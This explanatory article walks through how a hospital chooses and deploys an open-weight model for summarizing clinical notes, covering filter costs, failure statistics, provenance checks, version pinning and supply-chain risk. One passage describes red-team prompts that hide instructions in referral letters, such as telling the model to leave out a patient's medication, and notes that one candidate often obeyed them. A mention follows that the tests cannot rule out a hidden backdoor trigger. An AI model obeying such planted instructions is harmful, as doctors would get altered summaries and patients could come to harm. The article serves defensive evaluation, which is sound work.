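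**Published scores.** Staff spend four hours reading test results for summarization, medical text and safety, and choose 12 models. This favours publishers that can afford to test their models. Kahana and colleagues found that more than 90% of the strong but unpopular models they identified had no published results for the tasks they were good at. Staff may also choose a model that was trained on the test questions and does worse on real notes.

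The hospital doesn't break ties by likes or model card length. Few models have even two likes, and likes correlate only moderately with monthly downloads, the other usual measure of popularity (0.36 in Wu and colleagues' study).

### Testing the last twelve

The hospital runs its tests on an isolated machine, using 200 realistic notes that contain no patient data. A summary fails if it leaves out or changes a fact a doctor would need, such as an allergy.

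All 12 models first summarize the same 50 notes. Doctors take two minutes to check each summary, or 20 hours in total, and drop any model with more than three failures. The four remaining models then summarize the other 150 notes, and checking those summaries takes another 20 hours.

The first round uses only 50 notes, so a model can pass or fail by chance. A model that fails on 4% of notes in the long run has about a one in seven chance of failing on more than three of the 50 and being dropped. A model that fails on 10% has about a one in four chance of getting through. The second round can catch a weak model that got through by chance, but it doesn't retest good models that were dropped.

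The hospital also sends 300 red-team prompts to each of the four models. Many of the prompts hide an instruction in a referral letter, such as an order to leave out the patient's medication, because the real system will read letters from outside the hospital. Checking the 1,200 replies at 30 seconds each takes ten hours. One model often obeys the hidden instructions, so the hospital drops it.

The three finalists are Heron-8B-Instruct, Egret-8B and a medical fine-tune from a university. Experts spend two days on each, reading the settings and chat template, comparing the weights with those of the declared parent, and reviewing the failures from the earlier tests. The medical model's weights match a different parent from the one named on its page. There may be an innocent explanation, but the hospital can't rely on the declared licence or lineage, so it rejects the model.

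Egret failed on 6 of the 200 notes and Heron failed on 16. Both models failed on 2 of the same notes, so Egret alone failed on 4 and Heron alone on 14. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The hospital chooses Egret and keeps Heron as a replacement.

Egret's failure rate was 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4% to 6.4%. If the hospital summarizes 300 notes a day, it should expect about 4 to 19 faulty summaries. Egret is acceptable only because a doctor has the original note and can check important facts before acting on them. The tests can't rule out a hidden trigger.

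### Why the cheap filters come first

Running the first 50-note test on all 100,000 models of the right type and size would take doctors about 167,000 hours and cost $16.7 million. The earlier filters reduce this to 20 hours and $2,000.

A simple calculation shows how to order two checks. Suppose check A costs *a* per model and passes a share *p* of them, while check B costs *b* and passes a share *q*. If the results are independent, running A first costs *a* + *pb* per model, and running B first costs *b* + *qa*. A should go first if:

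*a* ÷ (1 − *p*) < *b* ÷ (1 − *q*)

Each side is the average cost of removing one model. For the hospital, checking publishers costs $500 and removes 39,400 models, or just over a cent each. The hospital's own tests cost $560 per model removed, and expert review costs $2,400. A cheap check can therefore be worth running first even if it removes only a few models.

By this measure, published scores should be checked before file formats and scanner results, because they cost $1.68 per model removed, compared with $2.50 for file formats and $10 for scanner results. The hospital checks them later because the change would save very little, and staff who already had a favourite might excuse a warning about it.

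Cost is one reason for the order. Another is that the hospital has to load a model to test it, so it should check for dangerous files first.

If every check has a fixed pass mark, the same models survive in any order, and the order changes only how much work the checking takes. A crude filter therefore rejects the same good models whether it comes first or last, so the hospital should make its early filters no stricter than necessary. It could also take ten models that the publisher filter removed and test them on the isolated machine. If several did better than Egret, the hospital would know that the filter was excluding many better models.

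### Keeping the choice valid

The hospital has approved one version of Egret-8B, but software that requests a model from the Hub by name normally gets the latest version. Each change to a repository has its own identifier, called a commit hash. A developer can pin the model to the approved version by specifying that version's hash when loading it. Oxford's checklist says to record the hash in the deployment settings and the organisation's list of models, and never to use a reference such as "latest" in production.

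The hospital also keeps an internal copy and loads the model only from there. The model then stays available if the publisher deletes the repository, and nobody can replace it by taking over the publisher's account. Before each release, the hospital checks the copy against the hashes from testing.

A pinned model doesn't receive corrections, so someone has to watch for warnings about Egret and the models it descends from. Developers can easily forget old models. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, studied 4,988 releases of 323 open-source projects. Developers changed the models they used in 406 of 2,814 updates (14%), about a third as often as they changed ordinary software libraries. They tended to add models without removing old ones, and documented model changes less often than library changes.

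Oxford's checklist requires a named owner, an approved use and a review date for every model. The owner should also know who receives alerts and what would trigger a review. At the hospital, a rise in the number of summaries that doctors correct could trigger one.

If the publisher releases new weights, the hospital reruns the scans, the 200 notes and the red-team prompts before switching. It also reruns the notes and prompts if it quantizes the model, edits the chat template or changes the software that runs it. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, similarly warned that its GLM-5.2 results may not hold for online services.

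The software around the model needs the same care. Attackers once published versions of Ultralytics, a package that runs YOLO image models, that installed cryptocurrency miners. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports that developers discovered the attack when they noticed discrepancies in the package and mining activity in their own applications. A hospital with a safe model could still have installed the malicious package. Oxford therefore advises pinning software packages as well, and scanning them along with any example code.

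The last protection, as for the helpdesk, is to limit what the model can reach. The hospital's summarizer sees one note at a time and can't go online, change records or run commands. Oxford recommends logging what the model does and storing the logs where it can't change them. Because these logs contain patients' notes, the hospital has to restrict access to them as carefully as access to the notes.

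Before anyone approves a model, Oxford asks whether they can trace where it came from and what it was trained on, whether it has passed structured tests that reflect real use, and whether it has a named owner, a recorded version and a review date. A "no" to any of these should pause approval. The question about training data is the hardest to satisfy because many publishers disclose little. If the hospital applied the rule strictly, it might have to reject Egret and every other finalist. If it makes an exception, it should record the reason and who accepted the risk.

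The hospital also needs a plan for taking the model out of use. In a sample of 753 posts about security problems, Nguyen and colleagues found that problems with models and data often had no concrete solution. If Egret develops a problem that nobody can fix, the hospital can switch to the tested copy of Heron, or doctors can go back to reading the full notes.
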